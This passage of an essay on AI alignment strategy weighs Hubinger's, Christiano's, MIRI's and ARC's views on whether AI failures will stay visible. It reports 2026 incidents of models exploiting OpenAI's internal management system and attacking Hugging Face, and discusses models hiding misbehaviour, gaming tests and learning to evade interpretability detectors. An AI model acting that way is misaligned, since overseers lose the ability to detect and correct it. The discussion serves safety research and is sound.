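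The incidents of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI took over two months to notice that its models were exploiting its internal management system, which counts against the idea that developers will catch problems promptly. But the models that attacked Hugging Face in July left written records that investigators could follow. We can't infer from either case how long it would take to catch a system that was good at leaving no evidence.

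Hubinger expects such systems. The misbehaviour people have seen so far is often melodramatic, and he thinks models partly copied it from fiction about AI. As models get better at predicting how a real superintelligence would act, training may favour characters based on those predictions, which would be better at hiding misbehaviour. Critics answer that no text by a real superintelligence exists for a model to learn from, so its guesses would more likely be incoherent than cunning. Hubinger responds that developers will train very hard for ability, and that whatever character results will have to be compatible with it.

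Visibility also depends on how far each model is ahead of the one that oversees it. Suppose successive models can complete tasks that take a person 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, each succeeding half the time. The gap between each model and the next grows from 4 hours to 8 and then 16, and Hubinger takes this kind of growth as a sign that oversight will get steadily harder. But if an 8-hour task can be split into two 4-hour halves, the first model would complete both halves a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for the second model. The same ratio would hold between every model and the next, so the gap measured this way would not grow. Hubinger doubts that the task of overseeing a smarter system can be split up so easily.

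He thinks looking inside models offers a better chance of keeping failures visible. A more capable model can get better at acting well during a test, but it isn't obvious that it gets better at not thinking about the test. Detecting a bad goal doesn't remove it, though, and training against the detector may only teach the model to evade it.

### Whether theory could arrive first

Nobody in this dispute is close to completing a theory of intelligence. MIRI originally planned to develop one before anyone built dangerous AI by other means, which seems very unlikely at the present pace of development. Anyone who still thinks the theory has to come first therefore needs the rest of the field to wait. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reproduces a draft treaty that would require this, under which countries would neither build superintelligence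 nor allow work that materially advances towards it. Christiano hoped a negative result would justify this kind of coordination, but the treaty calls for it without one.

A more limited theory might be enough to align prosaic AI. Hubinger wants a science of generalisation that would predict, from the details of a training run, whether the model will behave well in situations nobody can check. ARC wants explanations of what particular networks have learned. Neither project requires a general theory of intelligence, and both aim to explain the trained network, as Christiano wanted. But Hubinger and ARC also accept part of MIRI's complaint, since both think you can't tell from good scores alone why a model behaves well.

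Automated researchers could speed up work on this kind of theory, at least where it consists of mathematics that a computer can check. They would help less with defining catastrophe, which ARC has not yet done, because no automatic check can show that a definition captures what people care about.
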